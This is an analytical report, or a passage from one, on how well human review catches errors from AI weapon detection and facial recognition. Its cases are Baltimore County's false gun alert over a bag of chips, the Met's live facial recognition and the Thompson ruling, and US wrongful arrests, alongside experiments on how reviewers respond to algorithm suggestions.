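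The report to police also left out the doubt about the object. The principal told the school resource officer that it "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes reporting by the technology site Ars Technica. Six minutes after she contacted him, the first officer arrived in response to a report of a person with a weapon. Parker and Pryce, in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*, quote the police department's defence that its officers acted appropriately "based on the information provided at the time." That may be fair to the individual officers, but it is less convincing for the department, since one of its sergeants had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes earlier.

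### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system. The office published its report in November 2025, and The Baltimore Banner covered it in detail.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal got it as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image to look at the student's hand. The cancellation arrived as another text message, and the investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook it.

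The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

This is partly a design problem. A picture of a boy with something in his hand looks just as alarming after a reviewer has rejected it. According to the students' complaint, the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and could still take a screenshot of it. The cancellation would have been much harder to miss if the link had opened on a full-screen notice of it.

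The Inspector General's office recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and train its executive staff and the county police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November.

The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that districts send alerts to several people for redundancy, so that somebody follows up if one of them is busy. But each additional recipient could also start a response by mistake. Suppose twelve people receive each alert only for awareness, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. Over 5,000 cancelled alerts, they would cause about six needless police responses. A district can keep its redundancy without this risk by sending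 unreviewed alerts only to people who can validate or cancel them, and telling everyone else once a reviewer has confirmed a gun.

The benefit of better training is harder to judge. District staff told the investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but had no attendance records to prove it. According to UA.News, the investigators found that Kenwood's principal had received none. A trained principal would presumably have known that the district expects administrators with concerns to go directly to the central safety office, but Kenwood's principal did try to contact safety staff. An always-staffed phone line to the reviewers might have prevented the incident.

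### The lawsuit, and what the principal knew

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. They accuse Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the executive director of school safety and police officers of violating their constitutional rights, and allege negligence, false arrest and false imprisonment. They want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the allegations.

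The accounts conflict most sharply over whether the principal knew that reviewers had cancelled the alert. School officials and the Inspector General have said that she didn't. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that she had seen the video and photographs "and still overrides the cancellation". WBAL reports a weaker allegation, that she sent the school resource officer a screenshot when she should have received notice of the cancellation. According to International Business Times UK, the students allege only that she did not acknowledge the notice.

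"Override" suggests the principal knew of the cancellation and chose to ignore it. The reported facts fit that, but they fit equally well if she hadn't read the text message. The Inspector General's explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on what she told investigators, and she had an obvious interest in saying she hadn't seen the message. Records from her phone or from Omnilert might show whether she opened it, and the lawsuit may make them public.

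The order of events is much less doubtful. The district's timeline, the Inspector General's account and the students' complaint all indicate that the safety department cancelled the alert well before the police arrived. CBS News wrote in 2026 that the department cancelled it after the police had confirmed there was no weapon, which is probably wrong.

According to WMAR-2 News, the students also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Engel asked why none of the ten people in the police department who received the alert told those officers about the cancellation.

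Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for what the students went through and would respond to the complaint in court. It said the school's safety staff canceled the alert within about two minutes and everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. It added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled." The school system and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Soon after the incident, the superintendent had said the program "did what it was supposed to do", while a county councilman called it "a complete failure of the AI system."

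The superintendent has a point, because the software is supposed to send doubtful objects to people, and the district's reviewers caught this error. But the system a school buys also includes the text messages and the people who receive them, and at Kenwood four boys were handcuffed as a result. The students say that one officer thanked them for not running away and said that running "would have been a real problem." When a district decides who may call the police, it has to consider the risk that a child will be shot.

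### What the detector reacted to

The investigators concluded that the detector had not mistaken the Doritos bag itself for a gun. They said it reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. A spokesperson for Omnilert instead said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the image.

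If shiny bags cause the error, Omnilert can train the detector on more pictures of them. If the position of a hand is enough to cause it, a phone, wallet or set of keys could produce the same alert, and students carry those all day. Omnilert has claimed that its detector distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

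The alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the complaint. The rating may describe how closely the object resembles the guns in Omnilert's training pictures. It can't be the chance that a Baltimore County alert needs the police, because the Inspector General's office found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts staff have received since 2023 required a call to law enforcement. A principal who sees "90%" on her phone has no way to know what the rating measures, and might reasonably think the object is almost certainly a gun.

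The Inspector General's office also found no bias in the detector, reasoning that it analyzes moving objects and doesn't use a person's race or gender. Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that he still believes race played a part. A detector can make more errors for one group even if race is not an input, for example if an object in a dark hand is harder to make out in poor light. A stronger test would compare false-alert rates for different groups of students. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

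### Fewer than one alert in a hundred

The lawsuit's supporters often cite the Inspector General's figure as showing that over 99% of the alerts were false positives, which is close to what it measures but not the same. An alert about a school police officer's own pistol would correctly identify a gun but need no call to the police, and some alerts that do bring the police are false. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, officers searched Parkville High School, in the same county, because of an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. By the district's own description of its process, either a reviewer validated that false alert or somebody bypassed the reviewers again.

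Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is right, and the system covers 9,500 cameras, each camera would raise a false alert about once every two years, and most schools would see one about every two weeks. The share of useful alerts is tiny mainly because visible guns in schools are so rare, not because the detector makes errors constantly.

Checking alerts is clearly worthwhile here, because a probability below 1% is well within the range where review was justified under the earlier cost rule. If three people each spent two minutes per alert, 12 alerts a day would take 72 minutes of staff time across the whole county. However, staff have to be available whenever the detector is running, and the Kenwood alert arrived after seven in the evening.

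### Review by the vendor and by the school

Two groups of people reviewed the Kenwood alert and disagreed. According to the complaint, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image and approved it. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson similarly said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. The district's reviewers took one to two minutes and, according to the complaint, recognized a bag of chips.

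The extra time is probably only part of the explanation. UA.News reports that the district's staff reviewed camera footage, while the complaint describes Omnilert's staff reviewing an image. A few seconds of video, unlike a still image, could show a boy putting his hand into a bag and then to his mouth. The district's staff may also have known that football practice had just ended.

ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, also has its own staff review alerts. In Florida, they approved an alert triggered by a band student's clarinet, and the school went into lockdown. A remote reviewer has less context than school staff, who are used to seeing band students with clarinets and might have recognized this one at once.

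A vendor's reviewers also have a reason to pass doubtful alerts on to the school, even if they are very good at telling guns from other objects. Omnilert describes missing a real gun as "the worst possible outcome". The company may share the blame for a shooting if its staff cancel a real alert, while the school has to deal with any false alert they pass on, and its students may have to face the police.

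Baltimore County's figures suggest that the vendor's check leaves the district to do most of the screening. If Omnilert's staff had already approved the thousands of alerts that reached the district, fewer than one in a hundred of those alerts needed the police. This assumes that Omnilert's staff have screened alerts since 2023, which may not be true, because some vendors sell human review as an optional subscription. A district that pays extra for human review should ask what share of false alerts the reviewers remove.

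Review by the vendor still has advantages. It adds only seconds, if Omnilert's account is typical, and a company with hundreds of customers can afford to staff a monitoring room at night when a single school can't. It can also spare school staff the most obvious errors. But vendors' reviewers have approved alerts for a bag of Doritos and a clarinet, so their approval doesn't confirm that someone has a gun.

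The school's own check takes longer, and in a real attack the delay could lead to deaths. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived about two minutes after the dispatch. If the gun had been real and the reviewers had called the police as soon as they finished at 7:06, their review could have taken up half of the four minutes between the alert and an officer's arrival.

Schools could reduce this drawback by starting a milder response during the review. Staff could lock the outside doors at once and unlock them if the reviewers cancel the alert. A lockdown frightens children, as the one over the clarinet probably did, but staff can lift it within minutes. Armed officers should still wait for the check. At Kenwood, if the boys stayed near the same camera, anyone with access to the live feed could also have looked again during the 15 minutes between the cancellation and the dispatch.

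### A gun that no scanning camera saw

Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, also had Omnilert's software when a student opened fire there in January 2025. Two people died, including the attacker, and the software raised no alert for his handgun. Omnilert told CBS News that no vision-based system could have detected the gun because it "was not visible to the camera."

Human review cannot correct a missed detection, because reviewers see only the alerts that a detector raises. More monitoring staff, better training and a clearer app might all have helped at Kenwood, but they would have made no difference at Antioch, where reviewers had no alert to look at.

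Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the detector. According to Ars Technica, the survivor alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that its system could fail because of the camera's position, its angle or distance from the gun, the lighting or the visibility of the weapon. One of Omnilert's founders declined to answer the site's questions about the lawsuit.

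Omnilert's explanation may well be true, but it also describes a serious limit of the product. An attacker can keep a handgun in a bag or under a coat until he starts shooting, and by then the people around him know about it too. The software is most likely to give an early warning when someone carries a gun openly past a camera it scans, such as a rifle across a car park. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that districts usually pay to scan only some of a school's cameras, which makes an early warning less likely.

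Walk-through scanners can find hidden weapons, and a human check of their alerts is more conclusive because a guard can open the bag. But the scanners make many errors. In a pilot in New York subway stations, scanners from the company Evolv raised 118 false alerts and found 12 knives and no guns in about 3,000 searches, according to Parker and Pryce. About one alert in eleven was correct. Evolv also supplies Baltimore city's high schools, under a separate $5.5 million deal. Its scanners can also miss guns. In April 2025, two men carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in Australia while they were in use.

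### Evidence that the systems stop shootings

There is no good independent evidence that gun-detection cameras prevent school shootings. In 2025, the Maryland Center for School Safety reviewed weapon detection in all 24 of the state's school systems and concluded that no definitive research shows weapon detection reduces incidents.

Seven of the districts told the Center that their schools had become safer, citing a "huge deterrent effect" and fewer weapons coming into schools. Their replies covered metal detectors and walk-through scanners as well as cameras, and only four districts used camera software. The replies are also the impressions of officials who had chosen and paid for the equipment. The Center cites national research that found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimization, but the main review it relies on for this is about metal detectors and dates from 2011.

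Companies and districts cite individual successes. The Baltimore County councilman who asked for a review after Kenwood said officials had shown him cases where Omnilert's information helped prevent bad outcomes, but he gave no details. ZeroEyes counts its alerts and the people police apprehended after them. An arrest after an alert is evidence that the detector can find real guns and that someone acted on the alert. It doesn't show that the person was about to shoot anyone, or that nobody would have called the police without the software. A count of arrests also leaves out the guns the detector missed.

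A single district can't settle the question from its own records, because shootings are too rare. Suppose each school could expect one shooting every 5,000 years. Baltimore County's 165 schools would then have one about every 30 years, and the roughly 600 schools that Omnilert counts as customers would together have one about every eight years. A decade without a shooting would prove very little about the cameras. A useful study would need to compare thousands of schools with and without the software for many years, and account for the other security measures that schools tend to buy at the same time.

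Researchers could measure the parts of the system much sooner. They could use staged tests to measure how often the detector finds a visible gun, and district logs to measure how many false alerts each group of reviewers passes on and how long the reviewers take. The Center planned to gather formal evaluations of the systems' effectiveness and bias for its final report, due on 1 December 2026.

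## Live facial recognition on British streets

When London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scans faces in the street, about 98 or 99 alerts in a hundred identify the right person, whereas fewer than one in a hundred gun alerts in Baltimore County's schools needed the police. Met officers check each alert before they stop anyone. When so few alerts are wrong, this check can easily do more harm than good, because almost any correct match an officer rejects lets a wanted person walk away.

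Police use live facial recognition to look for people they already want to find, whereas a search of recorded footage may give them the first suspect in an investigation. The Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition since 2016, at first in trials and routinely since January 2020.

### From watchlist to stop

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the procedure in the Met's current policy, which dates from September 2024. Before a deployment, officers draw up a watchlist, which can include crime suspects, people wanted by the courts, offenders under court orders and missing people. In 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist had 15,537 entries.

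The software converts each watchlist photograph into a set of numbers called a biometric template. It does the same for each passing face and scores how similar that face is to those on the watchlist. A score above the threshold triggers an alert. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template immediately.

| Who | What they may decide |
|---|---|
| Authorising Officer | whether the deployment is proportionate and can go ahead |
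| Silver Commander | whether to suspend or end it once it is running |
| LFR Operator | watches the live feed, makes sure the system works and supports the officers on the street |
| Engagement Officers | whether a match is "viable", whether to approach the person, and whether they have grounds to search, detain or arrest |

The policy makes specially trained Engagement Officers responsible for both comparing the two images and stopping the person. They consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false match. An alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but the policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to the comparison and to any risk, such as a weapon.

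Officers should not treat an alert alone as enough to justify an arrest, search or detention, so they should normally make further enquiries first. If the person doesn't cooperate and an officer honestly believes it is necessary to use police powers at once, the officer can do so and make the enquiries as soon as practicable afterwards.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, academics who observed some of the Met's early trials, wrote in 2019 of a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat a match as a reason to stop someone when they should first have decided whether it was credible. The current policy rules out automatic stops, but its general expectation is a milder version of the same presumption.

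The system also blurs every face that hasn't triggered an alert. This protects the privacy of nearly everyone who walks past, but it means an operator watching the feed can't recognize a wanted person the software has missed. Only officers who happen to know the person's face can catch the miss.

### Wrong alerts per face and per alert

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on it. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software on footage from real deployments, at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly matched about 1 face in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, and 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both results equal about one error per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a watchlist of 15,537 would produce a false alert for about one face in 3,900.

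The Met's results on the street are much better than those in the laboratory. From January to early September 2024, according to Holgate and Farbey, it had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. In July, it raised the threshold to 0.62 and then to 0.64. None of its 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of the year was false. The higher threshold probably helped, but it can't explain the whole gap between the laboratory and the street, because the threshold was still 0.6 for most of the earlier period.

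The system presumably also missed more wanted people at the higher threshold. The street figures can't show how many, but staged tests with volunteers on the watchlist could.

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025. The force's announcement of the report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), credits deployments in that period with 962 arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. For the calendar year 2025, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts, also from more than three million faces. The campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of people scanned that year at 4.2 million, but the false alert rate is very low on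 either count.

These percentages measure how likely a passer-by is to trigger a false alert, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. The two figures can differ widely, as in a 2026 trial in Western Australia. According to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, police there scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were incorrect. The force published this as an error rate of 0.0009% of faces, but the eight errors were 3.8% of the alerts.

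| Deployment | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| London, January to early September 2024 | 0.003% | 2.1% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.0003% | about 1% at most |
| Western Australia, 2026 trial | 0.0009% | 3.8% |

The "about 1%" figure is based on the assumption that each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert. There would then have been at least 972 alerts in total, so the ten false alerts would be at most about 1% of them.

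In early 2024, Western Australia had fewer false alerts per face scanned than London, but a larger share of its alerts were false. This was possible because London had an alert for about every 700 faces and Western Australia had one for about every 4,300. London may have had longer watchlists, or more wanted people walking past its cameras. A force that reports only false alerts per face scanned can also lower this rate by putting its cameras somewhere busy, where they scan thousands more people who resemble nobody on the watchlist.

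### What the officers' comparison adds

The Met's figures give a rough idea of how well its officers filter out false alerts. Holgate and Farbey report that officers did not engage with the person in four of the 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. Over the slightly different period covered by the annual report, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

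Officers removed a third of the 12 false alerts if they rejected all four matches after comparing the images, and fewer if any of the four people disappeared into the crowd. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but even a third is far below the 95% that the hypothetical reviewer cancels. The officers also look at the same photographs as the software, so, as Eurasia Review points out, their agreement with it isn't independent evidence.

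Suppose 1,000 alerts include 980 correct matches and 20 false ones. A reviewer who rejects a third of the false alerts spares about seven people a mistaken stop. If she also rejects 5% of the correct matches, officers miss 49 wanted people. Unless a mistaken stop is about seven times as bad as missing a wanted person, officers would do better to approach everyone flagged. This is a good argument for the policy's general expectation. It also means that the share of correct matches officers reject matters a great deal, but the Met's headline figures don't include it.

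The conversation in the street then becomes the main check. Officers can learn a name, look at a document or consult a police record, which gives them information they can't get by looking at the photographs again. But an innocent person has to take part in this check, and it protects him only if the officers accept good evidence when he gives it.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past a facial recognition deployment near London Bridge station. He had just finished a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software matched him with his brother, who was the subject of a court arrest warrant. The brother had been accused of seriously injuring Thompson and had then allegedly broken his bail conditions.

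The match was wrong but understandable, because brothers often look alike and even a careful officer could find the faces similar. But Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that the officers kept him for 30 minutes. Thompson recalls that when he asked what he was wanted for, they answered, "that's what we're here to find out".

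Accounts differ on how the stop ended. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Thompson says he cooperated, but that his bank cards and passport did not convince the officers. Holgate and Farbey write that officers let him go after considering his brother's record on the Police National Computer, and that a copy of his passport photograph on his phone confirmed his identity. Both accounts could be true if he showed his documents first and the officers believed them only after seeing the record. If so, the officers should have checked the record before asking for fingerprints.

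This was more a failure of the second check than the first. The officers had noticed that the match was doubtful, but they left Thompson to resolve the doubt. The case also shows a weakness in the Met's claim that false alerts led to no arrests in the year to September 2025. Thompson's stop was earlier, but the claim would have been true even if it had happened that year, because the officers detained him without arresting him.

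### Bridges and the 2026 ruling

Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had watched the stop. They relied on an earlier case against South Wales Police, brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. He believed that the force's cameras had scanned him at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade.

The Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour in 2020 because the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. According to Ball, it also found that the police had not done enough to guard against racial or gender bias. But the court did not ban the technology or require an Act of Parliament. It said that scanning people without stopping them had a negligible effect on each person, and that the number of people scanned did not give this effect more weight.

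The Met began reviewing its policy in March 2024 and replaced it that September. In December, it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and he and Carlo withdrew their complaints about the old policy. The High Court therefore never decided whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully. It considered only whether the new policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

Much of the argument was about where the Met could put its cameras. The policy allows them in "crime hotspots" and on the access routes to them. Hotspots are small areas where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated for the claimants that the policy made 85% of the Met's territory available, or 62% counting only roads and paths. The Met replied that only 7.6% of London was both inside a hotspot and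 physically suitable. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports, because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful.

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They considered a broad discretion acceptable if rules stop officers from using it on a whim. The policy restricts why and where police can deploy live facial recognition and who can be on the watchlist, and it requires an Authorising Officer to refuse any disproportionate deployment. The judges called its chain of command "a far cry from the whim, caprice, malice or predilection of an individual officer."

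The human check played only a small part in this reasoning. Holgate and Farbey noted that an alert should not lead automatically to a stop or an arrest, and they quoted the general expectation that officers will engage. But the dispute was about discretion over where the cameras go. The judges did not assess how well officers compare faces, or what officers should do when they doubt a match. The claimants also did not ask them to decide whether the policy was proportionate. The ruling therefore does not prove that human review works.

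Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer, told Ball that the court's approach was defensible in strict public law terms but frustrating.

Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal. Big Brother Watch asked supporters to help pay for the appeal in *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. There appear to have been no reports since on whether the courts have given him permission to appeal.

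### The police case

The Met needs help because nobody can memorize 15,000 faces and pick one out of a crowd. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports the force's figure of more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024, including those of over 100 sex offenders. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the annual report were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Without these arrests, victims may live for years in fear of meeting the person again.

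Live facial recognition has led to few known mistakes. In one year, it scanned more than three million faces, and officers wrongly stopped six people, none of whom they arrested. Officers who rely on their memory of a photograph, or on a witness's description, would probably make far more mistakes for each wanted person they found. The software also deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, says that about 80% of Londoners support its use.

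The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and crime in the area was 10.5% lower than the year before. Without figures from similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to say how much of that fall the cameras caused.

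### The critics' case

The critics' main objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake. In Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Jasleen Chaggar argues that the cameras treat everyone who walks by as a suspect, even though people in Britain have a right to be presumed innocent. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces. Human review can't address this objection because it starts after the software has checked everyone's identity.

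The police reply that a scan lasting a fraction of a second, followed by deletion, does almost no harm. That is convincing for a single scan on a shopping street, but less so at a protest, where people may stay away because they expect cameras. Carlo told the court that she decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's coronation after the Met announced it would use facial recognition there. Deleting the data afterwards doesn't undo this harm, because it comes from expecting to be scanned.

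Critics also dispute that the technology mostly catches dangerous people. In *Responds to the Metropolitan Police’s 2025 live facial recognition report* (2025), Big Brother Watch points out that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists can include people who are merely subject to court orders, and officers may stop them to check that they are complying. According to the Home Office, police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. Supporters would call the other 79 stops useful supervision, while critics would object that those people had done nothing wrong that day.

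The most serious concern about accuracy is racial disparity. Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. The Met told the BBC that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Even a small sample can be informative, depending on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. If false alerts fell at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten would involve Black people would be about 5% if half of those scanned were Black, and about 1 in 2,400 if a quarter were.

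The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant racial difference in its test, according to a Met witness whose evidence the claimants did not challenge. Even with an algorithm that is equally accurate for everyone, Black passers-by could trigger more false alerts if Black people are overrepresented on the watchlists, because more people on the lists would resemble them. The Met could settle much of the argument by publishing the ethnic make-up of the watchlists and of the crowds at its deployments.

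### The government's planned law

The government consulted on new rules between December 2025 and February 2026. It announced its plans on 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). A new law would give police specific powers and obligations, and an independent body would monitor whether they comply. That body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police could use only software that has passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the policing minister said in October that the framework would be part of the Police Reform Bill.

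The law would also limit facial recognition to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present. Bridges's lawyers had asked for a similar limit, requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there, but the courts did not consider it necessary. The new limit may be much weaker, because with 15,000 names on a list, somebody on it "could" be present on almost any busy London street.

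In Big Brother Watch's *Comments on the Government's response to facial recognition public consultation*, Chaggar objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police break them. She wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the safeguards exist, but it is still expanding it, with £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government also plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement. This would add people not suspected of any violence to the watchlists, and longer watchlists produce more false alerts.

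The Home Office's announcement mentions the officer's check only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision a human one". It includes no rule that two people must confirm a match, as the European Union has, and no test of how well officers compare faces. The new regulator could, at little expense, require such a test and include pairs of close lookalikes, such as siblings.

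## Face searches of recorded footage and wrongful arrests in the United States

When police search recorded footage, the person on film has usually gone, and the man the software suggests may live hundreds of miles away. A passer-by whom a live camera wrongly flags can show the officer his passport, but this man may have no chance to clear himself before officers arrest him. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* counts at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested by June 2026 after relying on incorrect face recognition results. The true number is probably higher, because such a case tends to become public only if somebody sues or talks to a reporter.

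In several of these cases, someone checked the software's suggestion by comparing the two faces. This kind of check often fails because the search has already picked out the strangers who look most like the culprit.

### How a search produces a suspect

An investigator starts with a probe image, a still from a security camera. The software compares the face in it with every photograph in a database and returns the most similar ones as a candidate list. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the database may contain mugshots, driver's licence and passport photos, or pictures from social media. An examiner then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the still.

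Italian police use a system that searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*). A live camera system raises no alert if nobody scores above its threshold, but the Italian system returns 50 wrong people if the culprit isn't in the database.

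The similarity percentage doesn't solve this problem, because in a large database some stranger may look very much like the culprit.

A reviewer who is excellent at telling random strangers apart can still make many mistakes with the candidate lists that face searches produce. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a careful reviewer. She would almost never make a mistake when comparing the culprit with people chosen at random. But a database of ten million people would contain about 100 of these lookalikes, and the software would put many of them near the top of the list.

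### How often reviewers pick the wrong face

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists like these. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, to pick the right face.

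| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without finding any fraud. The passport officers did find some of the applicants, but they also picked many innocent strangers.

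The officers had worked for the passport office for eight years on average, and those who had worked there longer were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by testing them. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, though they overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else. This pattern is useful in criminal work, where picking the wrong face can put an innocent person in jail, but seven examiners are a very small sample.

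In an older experiment, participants made errors only 30% of the time with lists of ten faces that people had picked from a much smaller collection. Ageing since the passport photographs were taken may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why White's participants did so badly when the applicant wasn't on the list. White and colleagues think the software had found more convincing lookalikes.

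Face recognition software has improved a lot since 2015, so its candidate lists should include the right person more often. But when the right person isn't in the database, better software presumably finds even closer lookalikes. Police also work with worse pictures than passport photographs, and many agencies don't require the people who run their searches to have training in comparing faces.

Naser and colleagues tested 180 untrained people on lists of 50 faces, some of them computer-generated. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list, and could compare any candidate side by side with the original. When the right face was absent, they picked a wrong one in 28% of lists shown as a grid and in about 40% of lists shown one face at a time or in columns of four. Participants who made more side-by-side comparisons also picked somewhat more wrong faces. The comparisons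 may not have caused the errors, because people who are unsure probably compare more, but they didn't bring these participants' error rate down to that of the others.

### What people do with the software's answer

A person reviewing a candidate list also knows that the software rated the faces as similar. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports that this sort of knowledge changed people's answers. The researchers gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the decision of a computer or another person. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the test, so each pair appeared with both.

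| Label | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how similar two faces had to look before they answered "same person". The labels don't seem to have made volunteers pay less attention to the faces, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder might not help much. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, so a second officer who knows the first one's conclusion may be swayed in the same way.

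People also reject correct advice from face recognition systems. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids*, found that people judged pairs of faces more accurately with a simulated system's help than without it, but never as accurately as the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, count five experiments with this result. Participants overruled many of the system's correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes even when it made them only on pairs that people usually find easy.

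Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found the same thing with 129 people. They truthfully told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants were right 65.3% of the time before they saw its answer and 78.9% afterwards, but would have scored 92.3% by copying it. About 21 of every 100 final answers were wrong, while the system was wrong in only about eight of those 100 cases, so at least 13 of the 21 errors must have come from people disagreeing with the system when it was right.

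On the few pairs where the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate than they had been alone. However, the participants were members of the public, and the faces disappeared from the screen before the system's answer appeared, so they couldn't look again as a real reviewer could. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who did well with a system's help tended to be already good at matching faces.

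A person still has to review the results of a police face search, because a search that always returns candidates cannot report that none of them is the suspect. The systems in these experiments could classify a pair as different people, and half of Hua's pairs did show the same person. The results therefore don't justify arresting the first candidate on the list without review.

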